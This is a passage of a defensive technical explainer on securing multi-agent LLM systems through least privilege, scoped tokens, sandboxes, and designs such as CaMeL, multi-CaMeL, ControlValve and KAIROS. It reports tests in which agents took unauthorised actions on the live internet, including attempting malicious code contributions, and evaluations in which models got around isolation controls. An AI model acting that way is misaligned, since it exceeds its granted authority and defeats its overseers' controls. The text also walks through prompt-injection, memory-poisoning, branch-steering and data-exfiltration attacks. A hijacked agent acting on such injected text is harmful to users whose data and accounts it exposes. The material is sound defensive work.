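Restricting permissions is another defence against SQL injection. If a website's database account can only read the product list, an attacker's command to delete customer records fails, even if the database accepts it as genuine. Developers can protect agents in the same way, by assuming that an attacker will eventually hijack one and limiting what each can reach. Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege, which means giving each program only the permissions its task requires. The limits apply whether or not the model detects the attack.

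### From 80 permissions to two

Suppose a company's coding agent can read and write in all 40 of the company's code repositories, which amounts to 80 permissions if reading and writing are counted separately. A developer asks the agent to read a design document in one repository and comment on an issue in another. If commenting counts as writing, the task needs two permissions. It doesn't need the other 78, but an attacker who hijacks the agent can use them too.

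Suppose 30 of the repositories are private and 10 are public. An attacker who wants to publish the company's secrets can copy from any private repository to any public one, so the full grant gives 30 × 10 = 300 routes. With only two permissions, there is one route if the document is private and the issue is public, and none otherwise. So an agent that has lost 97.5% of its permissions may still be able to leak the document it is working on.

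Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 30 April 2026. The guidance advises organisations never to give an agent "broad or unrestricted access", and to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. In one of its scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent wide access to finance, email and contracts for convenience, and reviews these permissions only at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

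Overly broad permissions seem to be common. NHIMG, an industry group concerned with the identities of software and AI agents, cites a 2026 survey in which 70% of organisations gave AI systems more access than they would give a person doing the same job. NHIMG also reports an incident rate of 17% among organisations that kept AI access to a minimum, compared with 76% among those that gave AI systems too much. This difference doesn't prove that narrow permissions prevented incidents, because organisations that restrict their agents are probably more careful in other ways and may use agents less.

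### What an access token can limit

Developers often grant permissions through OAuth, a standard for giving one program limited access to an account at another service. The user approves the program's request for access, and a login service issues the program an access token. The service that holds the data enforces the token's limits, so they apply even when an attacker controls what the model does. The table shows four common limits for an agent that needs to read one repository.

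| Limit | Example | What it prevents | What a hijacked agent can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Read repository A | Changing repository A or opening repository B | Read and misuse anything in repository A |
| Audience | Valid only at the code service | Using the token at another service | Misuse the code service |
| Expiry | Valid for ten minutes | Using a stolen token tomorrow | Act within the ten minutes |
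| Sender binding | Works only with the agent's private key | Using a stolen token without the key | Use its own key |

Of these, scope does the most to limit a hijack in progress, because the hijacked agent is the token's rightful holder. Audience and sender binding mainly protect against token theft. Expiry can also help against a hijack that persists in memory, provided the next session must get a new token for its own task.

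In August 2026, NIST's *Back to the Future* argued that developers could already give agents tightly scoped tokens for a single recipient. Many instead use a permanent API key, which often gives access to everything a service offers, because this is the fastest way to get a trial running. They also leave keys in configuration files and logs. A hijacked agent that can read those files may gain access that nobody meant to give it.

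Scopes themselves can be too coarse. A service usually defines them in advance, and if it offers only "read repositories", a developer cannot request access to a single repository. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension for more detailed permissions. With it, a program could request access to one named repository, if the service supports that level of detail.

The service also needs to check permission at each call. In another scenario from ASD's ACSC, a customer-support agent keeps using authorisations it received at startup. An attacker compromises the agent's scheduling component and uses the old authorisations to call sensitive account functions, then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

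### Passing authority down a chain

Suppose the coding agent is now an orchestrator, and it asks a summarising agent to read the design document. The easiest way to give that agent access is to pass along the user's full token. The summarising agent then holds all 80 permissions while it reads text that a stranger may have written. If the text hijacks it, the code service can check only the token, which is valid and belongs to a known user. This recreates Hardy's confused deputy problem, and each further agent that receives the token could become another confused deputy.

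Token exchange, another OAuth extension, avoids this:

1. The orchestrator presents its token to the login service and requests one that lets the summarising agent read a single repository.
2. The login service checks that the orchestrator may delegate this work and that the user has the permission in question.
3. It issues a new, short-lived token for the code service. The token can identify both the user and the agent acting for them.
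4. The summarising agent uses the new token, and the code service refuses any request outside its scope.

The extension allows the login service to narrow the token but doesn't force it to, so the company still needs a rule that delegated permissions may shrink but never grow. One way to write the rule is:

E = U ∩ A ∩ T

U is the set of permissions the user has, A is the set the company allows the agent to hold, and T is the set the task needs. The agent receives E, the permissions that appear in all three sets. In the example, the user has 80 permissions. The company lets summarising agents read but never write, which leaves 40, and the task concerns one repository, which leaves one.

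Limiting an agent to its user's permissions prevents a common mistake, in which a junior employee uses a powerful agent to do something the employee could not do directly. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* also recommends this limit for agents that work for a user. It distinguishes them from agents that start on a schedule or an alarm, with no user involved. The company deploying such an agent has to set the limits itself, since there are no user permissions to cap them.

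Narrower tokens protect the lower end of the chain better than the top. Permissions shrink as work passes down, but text still comes back up, so a hijacked summarising agent with one permission can send a false report to an orchestrator with 80. Trail of Bits therefore advises developers to treat every agent as possibly compromised, and not to let an agent with many permissions trust the output of one with few. Giving the orchestrator fewer permissions would also help. If it only needs to assign work, it could be allowed to request narrow tokens for other agents but not to open the repositories itself. A hijacked orchestrator could still request the wrong tokens, so the login service would need to check each request against the limits of the task.

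Delegation from one agent to a second and then a third remains difficult, and the login company WorkOS notes that NIST treats it as an open question. A draft specification called Transaction Tokens is designed to carry details of the original authorisation along the chain and narrow that authorisation at each step. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* adds that delegation works differently when it crosses from one organisation to another, as it often does in A2A.

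### Permissions that are safe apart

Suppose the company divides its work between two agents with separate tokens. A reading agent can open private repositories but receives no content from outside the company and cannot publish. An issue agent reads reports from strangers and posts public comments but cannot open private repositories.

| | Private data | Untrusted content | Outside communication |
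|---|---|---|---|
| Reading agent | Yes | No | No |
| Issue agent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both, if they exchange messages | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose one agent can read private code, and another can read issue reports and post public replies. Neither can leak the code by itself. But if they can exchange messages, an instruction planted in a report could lead the second agent to ask the first for a private file and then post the answer. Reviewing each agent's permissions separately would not reveal this danger.

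The three columns are Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta". To split permissions by this rule, a developer has to apply it to every group of agents that can exchange text, including through a shared folder or stored memory, and keep at least one of the three out of each group. For example, a company could block the issue agent from sending anything to the reading agent, and have a person pass along any question that needs private code.

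Trail of Bits demonstrated the combined version by extending its attack on a web agent's memory. With the false preference already saved, the web agent opened a page of medical records. Another page contained unfinished code, which the web agent completed using the records. It then passed the code to a second agent, which ran it and sent the records out. Trail of Bits recommends separate operating modes, so that a system cannot send data out while it has access to untrusted content. The developer also has to clear the context window and memory between modes, or the hostile text will still be there when the restriction ends.

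Memory can have narrow permissions too. Trail of Bits mentions a weather system that needs to remember only whether the user prefers Fahrenheit or Celsius. If those are the only two values it can store, a malicious web page can make it save the wrong unit but not an instruction.

The trifecta is harder to apply than it looks, because outside communication includes more than sending messages. An agent that can only fetch web pages may still be able to leak a password by putting it in the address it requests. Some jobs also need all three parts. An email assistant, for example, reads private messages, some from strangers, and sends replies. Its developer could let it write drafts and leave the sending to the user, but that would make it less convenient.

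The rule also doesn't cover every hijack, because it concerns only data theft. An agent that reads a hostile page and can delete files can do damage without private data or an outside connection. In Unit 42's demonstration, the unwanted share purchase required only text from a malicious agent and permission to trade. So developers also need to separate untrusted content from actions that are expensive or hard to reverse.

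### Trust zones and sandboxes

The NSA recommends that developers build these separations into the network by placing agents, plugins, models and users in different trust zones, each with its own controls. A powerful internal model, for instance, should not accept data from a public-facing plugin without checking it. Tools can be divided the same way, with a weather tool using public data and health records available only through tools with tighter access. For private data, the NSA prefers an MCP server on the organisation's own machines.

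The NSA suggests placing a filtering proxy at the edge of a zone. All outgoing traffic must pass through this program, which permits only listed addresses and types of request. It could block a request that carries the password in its web address, if the attacker's site is not on the list. It would be less useful when the leak goes through a permitted service, as in the GitHub case, where the leak went to GitHub itself.

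The NSA also advises developers to isolate each tool in a sandbox, using the operating system's security features, and to deny it any files or internal networks it doesn't need. Sandboxes matter most for agents that run on a user's computer under the user's account, because such an agent may be able to open every file the user can without an OAuth token. For this case, NIST recommends a tightly controlled container in which the agent can run code without reaching the rest of the machine. OpenClaw's sandbox, which has to be turned on manually, stopped the worm that Zhang and colleagues tested.

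An agent can also do harm without leaving its sandbox. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to contribute malicious code to a public project, and there was also a campaign to persuade a project maintainer to approve a change. No outsider had hijacked these agents, and they didn't have to escape because they already had more access than the task's designers meant them to use. Attackers exploit the same kind of excess access when they hijack an agent.

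Sandboxes can also fail. Bhushan contrasts the British tests with evaluations at OpenAI in which models got around isolation controls and reached other companies' systems. NIST warns that even an agent with strict limits may gain more access by exploiting a flaw or finding forgotten credentials. A sandbox should therefore contain only the credentials the task needs.

### NIST's work on agent identity

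A service can give each agent its own permissions only if it can tell the agents apart. People often let an agent log in with their own password, and NIST objects that this makes it impossible to tell who did what. It wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. According to *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, from the authorisation company Permit.io, the allied guidance also calls for a separate cryptographic identity for each agent, with credentials for high-impact actions issued when they are needed. Separate identities let investigators withdraw a compromised agent's access without stopping the others.

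NIST's project is still at an early stage. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, set out the questions in February 2026 in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. One of them concerns data that an agent combines from several sources. A user may have permission to see each source but not the combined answer, and ordinary permission checks can miss this. The August post drew on public comments on that paper. A second post in October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), gave principles for managing agent identities. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which now uses "SI" for "super intelligence", still invites comments on what the project should produce.

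According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the project's proposed scope also does not include managing access for external agents from untrusted sources, although later versions may. A company could use the results to restrict its own orchestrator, but would need other rules for an A2A agent from an untrusted source.

### Who decides what a task needs?

Least privilege is easiest to apply when developers know the task in advance, but they use agents partly because they don't. NCCoE asks how to set minimum permissions when an agent's necessary actions are hard to predict. In the repository example, the design document might refer to code in a third repository that the agent cannot open, and a strict limit would then stop useful work.

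An agent can start with few permissions and request more when it needs them. This usually keeps its access limited, but a hijacked agent can make requests too, and text planted by an attacker can supply a plausible reason. It is safer for ordinary software to set the limits from the user's request before any agent reads outside material. That works well for a routine job such as filing invoices, but poorly for an open-ended one such as finding out why a website is slow.

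Frequent requests also interrupt the work. A developer could instead grant access for a whole job, for example by letting an agent read any of the website's five repositories for one afternoon. This is more access than the task will need, but far less than access to 40 repositories with no end date. The allied agencies' advice to avoid sensitive tasks altogether is safer still, but a company that followed it strictly would have to keep agents away from much of its own code and email.

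### Approval prompts

Many products leave difficult cases to the user, who has to click "allow" before the agent goes ahead. NIST warns that too many prompts cause consent fatigue, in which people approve requests by habit. It compares this with attacks that send someone repeated login notifications until they accept one. The comparison is plausible, but NIST gives no figure for how often users approve agents' requests by habit.

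An approval rate would be hard to interpret on its own. If users approved 95% of prompts, they might be careless, or 95% of the requests might be fine. A useful experiment would mix rare harmful requests into ordinary work and count how many of them users approved. Suppose an agent asks for approval 60 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful. The user would see a harmful one about every 17 days, after nearly 1,000 harmless ones, and few people would still be reading closely.

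Even an attentive user needs accurate information, which the confirmation box in the WhatsApp demonstration did not provide. NIST adds that an agent's questions can be a way to obtain passwords, and under MCP's rules developers should not use such questions to request sensitive information.

NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce the number of prompts. The user reviews the agent's planned actions once, and the agent needs no further permission while it keeps to the plan. Approval prompts seem most useful for rare actions that are hard to undo, such as paying a new supplier. A payment prompt should show the actual recipient and amount from the tool call, because a hijacked model could write a misleading summary.

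### Harm from a permitted action

An attacker can do a lot of damage with permissions that an agent needs. ASD's ACSC describes an agent that installs security patches and can write anywhere on the company's computers. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and tidy up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs and the evidence in them. Narrower write access would have protected the logs, but the agent could still install a bad patch because it needs permission to install patches.

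A minor permission can also have large effects if another system reacts to its use. The sorting agent that Lisichkin attacked only had to post a comment, but a comment can start a more powerful agent. When developers assess an agent's permissions, they should therefore include what other agents will do in response. An agent also needs no special permission to give its user a false answer, as the agents that Wang and Mannby misled did.

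The two-permission task has the same problem. The agent must be able to read the private design document and comment on the public issue, but a developer may want the comment to be based only on the public discussion. OAuth scopes can permit or forbid the comment, but they cannot make permission depend on whether the comment's text came from the private document. A program outside the model must track where the text came from to enforce that restriction.

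## Can a system be built so that injected text cannot change what the agents do?

Developers can try to recognise hostile text, or they can limit what any text can make an agent do. The first approach includes training a model to resist injection, marking outside text as data, and running a detector over whatever an agent reads. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) accept that a detector makes attacks harder, because the attacker has to fool both it and the agent. But they call such defences heuristic, because none can guarantee to stop the next attack. For example, the guardrail in *A2ASecBench* still let through most of the flooding and script attacks.

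The second approach assumes that some hostile text will reach a model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input should be unable to trigger a harmful action. Parameterised queries protect databases in this way, without recognising malicious commands. Narrow permissions also help, but they can't stop an agent from using a permitted tool for the wrong reason. Preventing this requires control over the order of the agent's actions and where its data goes.

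### Control-flow integrity

In software security, control-flow integrity means a program can follow only paths that a policy permitted in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapt the idea to agents. They define a control-flow plan as a program that determines which tools an agent calls, and in what order, given the results that come back. An agent has control-flow integrity if it keeps to a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information.

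A plan can contain branches, such as paying an invoice if it is unpaid and stopping otherwise. A false invoice could make the agent take the wrong branch, but it could not add a third branch that emails the company's accounts to a stranger.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives a single agent this property. It develops Simon Willison's "dual LLM" idea, in which one model plans and another reads. Suppose a developer asks an agent to answer a question in a public issue, and the agent also has access to a private design document. The planning model might write this program:

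```
issue = read_issue(12)
reply = reading_model("Draft a reply", issue)
post_comment(12, reply)
```

1. The planning model writes the program from the user's request and the tool descriptions. It has not seen the issue.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line and stores the issue's text under the name "issue". The planning model never sees the text.
3. The interpreter gives the text to the reading model, which has no tools. If the issue contains an instruction to publish the design document, this model can only write a bad reply.
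4. Before posting, the interpreter checks where the reply came from and whether the developer's rules allow it to go there.

The planted instruction fails because no line of the program opens the document. This holds even if the reading model obeys the attacker completely.

The guarantee depends on what the planning model reads. Peters-Gill and colleagues count tool descriptions as trusted information, so a poisoned description reaches the planner directly. A poisoned Agent Card would too, if the developer included its text in the planner's input. Separating the two models does not protect against this, so developers still need to review and pin descriptions. The separation also does not help when users unknowingly paste an attacker's text into their own requests.

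### Labels that travel with the data

The interpreter's last check relies on provenance labels. In the notation of Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, a label is a set that can contain U for untrusted, S for secret, both or neither. A new value takes the labels of everything that went into it. If the reply drew on both the issue and the design document, its label L would be:

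L(reply) = L(issue) ∪ L(document) = {U} ∪ {S} = {U, S}

The developer can then block the comment tool from accepting anything labelled S, and the payment tool from accepting a recipient labelled U. The first rule keeps the private document out of the public comment, which OAuth scopes could not do.

Labels protect data only where the software tracks it, and Garby and colleagues found two gaps in CaMeL. In a simplified version of the first, a program sets a variable to "true" and changes it to "false" if an account balance is below some threshold. When the balance is above the threshold, the line that makes the change never runs, so CaMeL never labels the variable secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is above the threshold. The second gap is a loop that retries failed programs and runs outside the tracked part of the system. An attacker could extract a secret one bit at a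 time from whether the policy blocked each attempt.

Garby and colleagues built an agent on a small programming language and used the proof checker Lean to prove that labels spread correctly in it. In a banking test, the agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and did about as much useful work as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's useful work, so the labels reduce useful work beyond any reduction from the fixed plan. Even with the proof, somebody still has to write the policy by deciding which labels each tool should refuse.

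Most agents have no such separation, so software outside the model cannot tell which text influenced which output. The software could label each action with everything the agent had read so far, but Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) point out in *KAIROS* that this would hold up nearly every action after the first untrusted text. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) adds that agents store text in memory or give it to sub-agents and use it again later, which breaks the record of where the text came from. *SafeFlow* (2026) tries to preserve that record across a team of agents by putting messages, delegated tasks and tool calls in one graph and labelling each of them.

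### False data inside a valid plan

Even with a fixed plan, injected text can change the content an agent produces. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. Text planted in the calendar cannot add a recipient or make the assistant open another file, but it can rewrite the whole email. The boss might then miss a meeting or go to one that an attacker invented. A fixed plan would also not stop forged records like those of Wang and Mannby, since they change an answer without changing any step.

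False data can also determine which branch of a plan runs. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* and tested it on agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner cannot see the screen, so its plan has to cover whatever might appear. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted. While the plan runs, a second model describes what is on the screen.

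The researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent's plan included a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site while still following its plan. Comparing the screen with the page's code caught only some versions of the attack. A second attack, which altered the pixels of an advertisement, also got past a check by another model. Data rules are hard to apply here because the coordinates of a click don't show what the click will do.

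Foerster and colleagues say their design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance when a task counts as done if any of five attempts succeeds. With one attempt, the figure was 28%.

### Extending CaMeL to several agents

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill and colleagues) covers teams in which one agent calls another as if it were a tool. It defines a team as M = (A, H, T), where A is the set of agents, H is a tree showing which agent may call which, and T is the set of tools. Each agent treats its caller as its user, which makes boundary laundering possible.

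They also prove that if a team has at least two agents and any tool returns untrusted text, some user request will break the team's control-flow integrity, even if every agent has it individually. If the agent with the tool can call another agent, some request will make it include the tool's result in its instruction to that agent. If it cannot, its caller can receive the result and include it in a second instruction to the same agent. Either way, a planner reads untrusted text. The proof assumes that agents are flexible enough to accept such requests, so the remedy is to stop them from building instructions out of tool results.

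Their extension, multi-CaMeL, does this by splitting each call between agents into a message and variables. The receiving planner reads the message, which contains the instruction. The variables contain data, which the planner can refer to by name but cannot read. The interpreter rejects any call whose message depends on a tool result, and the data keeps its labels when it moves to the next agent. In the job-applicant example, the notification agent's planner would read only an instruction to send the enclosed text to a colleague. The planted line would arrive as part of that text, and no planner would act on it.

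The researchers ran the same 949 attacks with no defence, with CaMeL on each agent separately, and with multi-CaMeL. They set no data rules, so the test measured control flow alone. Each cell gives the three results in that order.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% / 0% / 0% | 87% / 73% / 66% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% / 0% / 0% | 91% / 84% / 84% |
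| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% / 0.5% / 0% | 78% / 38% / 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% / 0.4% / 0% | 76% / 42% / 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% / 0% / 0% | 28% / 13% / 7% |

Claude Fable 5's task figures cover only the 45 tasks it did not refuse. Every attack that got past the separately protected agents used boundary laundering, and multi-CaMeL stopped all of them. Those attacks were rare, but an attacker who knew the design would target that gap.

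Peters-Gill and colleagues call the loss of useful work modest for the strongest models. That seems generous for GPT-5.5, which had resisted every attack without protection and, once protected, lost about a quarter of the tasks it had been completing. Protecting such a model is justified only by attacks that this benchmark does not contain. GPT-5.5 lost less on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, where its score fell from 88% to 80%. GPT-4.1's score fell from 81% to 48%.

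Most of the lost tasks needed a step that became clear only after a tool returned its result. In others, a sub-agent could not find data for the requested machine or period and returned data for a different one. The orchestrator used that data because its plan was already fixed.

A completed task can also be less useful than the score implies. In one example that the researchers present as a success, the user wanted feedback on two people's websites. The planner wrote praise for one site's "clean design" into the plan before any agent had opened the page.

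Multi-CaMeL works for teams of agents arranged as a tree. It would need further rules to cover agents that message one another freely, share memory or call one another in loops. Loops and shared memory let hijacks grow in the demonstrations by Trail of Bits.

### ControlValve and the graph of permitted calls

*Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers can evade defences in which a model judges whether each agent call is relevant to the user's goal, even if that model is an advanced one. Three of the researchers had earlier named control-flow hijacking.

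In their alternative, ControlValve, a model first generates a graph of the calls that agents may make to one another, with a rule in ordinary language for each permitted call. While the agents work, software checks every call against the graph. A model then judges whether the call's content and context obey the rule.

For the harmless request at the start, to summarise a web page and save the result, the graph might look like this:

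```
user <--> orchestrator <--> browsing agent
               ^
               |
               v
           file agent

           code agent   (no edge leads here)
```

The table shows how ControlValve would treat four calls.

| Call by the orchestrator | In the graph? | Rule on the edge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing agent, to open the user's page | Yes | Open only the address the user gave | Goes ahead |
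| Code agent, to run a file because of a false error message | No | None | Blocked |
| File agent, to overwrite a settings file | Yes | Write only to the file the user named | Blocked if the model applies the rule correctly |
| File agent, to save a false summary in the right file | Yes | Write only to the file the user named | Goes ahead |

The second call fails however convincing the error message is, because software checks the call against a list. A model judges the third call, and the attacker may have written some of the text that model reads. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that if the model that writes the rules makes them too loose, the gap remains for the whole task.

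The graph also helps less when the user's request requires running code, because the graph must then include the code agent, and only the rule can distinguish the right program from the attacker's. AutoGen's Round-Robin orchestrator had the same problem.

Unlike CaMeL, ControlValve does not require a complete program before the work begins, so it should handle unexpected situations better. Hempel and colleagues and *AgentDyn* both leave it out of their comparisons of defences, described below, so it is hard to tell whether it reduces the agents' useful work more or less than CaMeL does.

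### Six designs for narrower jobs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on the current kind of language model can be reliably safe. They suggest building agents that do less, and describe six patterns for doing so. A developer can combine several of them.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Mislead the choice, if it is in the user's request |
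| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the inputs to those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer for its own document |
| Dual LLM | A planner handles data by name, and a model without tools reads it | Change the data |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a full program, as in CaMeL | Change the data or the branch |
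| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the reply through the retrieved data |

Map-reduce suits a job such as finding this month's invoices and emailing them to the accounts department. A model looks at each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. Because the answer can only be yes or no, it cannot carry an instruction to the agent that sends the email. Text injected into a file can still cause that file to be wrongly included, but the attacker could have achieved the same by submitting a fake invoice.

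### When nobody can plan the task in advance

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. This favours defences that fix the plan in advance. *AgentDyn* introduces 60 tasks that all require replanning and include a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that tells the customer to log in. CaMeL, one such defence, completed none of these tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison.

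The test's design nearly guaranteed that zero, because every task needed a step that the agent could discover only after starting. The result shows that the limit exists, but not how often ordinary work reaches it. Foerster and colleagues argue that many tasks are more predictable than they look, and that a planner can list most of the likely surprises in advance. That seems right for cookie notices, but it would not help much with an investigation in which each finding determines where to look next.

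Hempel and colleagues built KAIROS for this kind of work. The agent runs in an isolated machine and can plan freely, while software tracks the origin of the data in everything the agent tries to send or change. Rules decide most actions immediately. If the rules cannot decide, KAIROS holds the action until a second model can judge it with more evidence. Where possible, the agent continues on a temporary copy in the meantime.

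Suppose a set-up guide makes a coding agent install a script that runs whenever the agent saves its work to the project's history. Many legitimate guides do the same, so KAIROS holds the change. When the agent next saves its work, the script tries to send out a private key. The rules block this, and the second model discards the script.

The table gives results from Hempel and colleagues and *AgentDyn*. Each cell shows the attack success rate, then the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

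| Defence | AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 | AgentDyn, with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% / 83% | 38% / 53% |
| Repeating the user's request after outside text | 45% / 88% | 31% / 63% |
| A detector that looks for injected text | 9.5% / 40% | 0.9% / 0% |
| Progent, which restricts tool calls | 11.5% / 78% | 1.7% / 7% |
| CaMeL with data rules | 0.2% / 38% | 0% / 0% |
| KAIROS | 2.7% / 85% | 1.7% / 52% |

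The detector did as badly as CaMeL on AgentDyn's tasks because it could not tell a helpful instruction from a malicious one. KAIROS has the best balance, but its own developers ran the comparison. They tested each configuration only once and used simulated tools instead of the isolated machine.

KAIROS also relies on a model's judgement, because a second model decides on the actions that its rules cannot settle. When Hempel and colleagues made KAIROS refuse all such actions instead, attack success on AgentDojo barely changed, but completed tasks fell from 85% to 43%. The second model therefore accounts for about half of the completed tasks, and it has to read untrusted text to do so. When an attacker rewrote each injection over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. Those attacks exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, so the second model treated the document's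 instructions as the user's own. No label can settle such a case, because the user has given some authority to text that someone else wrote.

Another compromise is to plan one step at a time while hiding untrusted results from the planner. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduces FIDES, which works this way, and reports a modest loss of useful work on AgentDojo. But when Foerster and colleagues adapted FIDES and CaMeL to computer use, FIDES used about 30 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, and CaMeL about twice as many.

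*Deny Without Disabling* (2026) tested a gate that checks actions in multi-agent systems before they take effect. With Qwen3-32B, the gate prevented attacks, but the share of tasks completed fell by 28 percentage points. That comparison was exploratory and covered only 32 pairs of runs. With a Claude model, no attack succeeded with or without the gate, and the system completed about two-thirds of its tasks either way.

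### When the other agent follows different rules

Multi-CaMeL protects a team because the same interpreter enforces the rules on both sides of every call. An outside company's agent may put everything it receives into one context window, and the caller cannot check whether it does. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) proposes keeping verified provenance with a message after delivery, but both companies would have to support this.

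A developer can still enforce rules on their own side. The interpreter can label everything a remote agent returns as untrusted, including status reports and mid-task questions, and keep it away from the planner. If the remote agent falsely claimed that the user had approved a deletion, nothing would be deleted, because the plan contains no deletion. The interpreter can also refuse to send the remote agent anything labelled secret unless the user has approved that recipient.

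These rules cannot protect the remote agent from the text it receives. In the earlier example of the outside storage company, the orchestrator could follow its plan and pass the summary as data, but the summary would still contain the planted line. If the storage company's agent obeyed that line, it could share the user's folder with the stranger. A token scoped only to saving one file would prevent this, provided the company's software checks the token before sharing anything.
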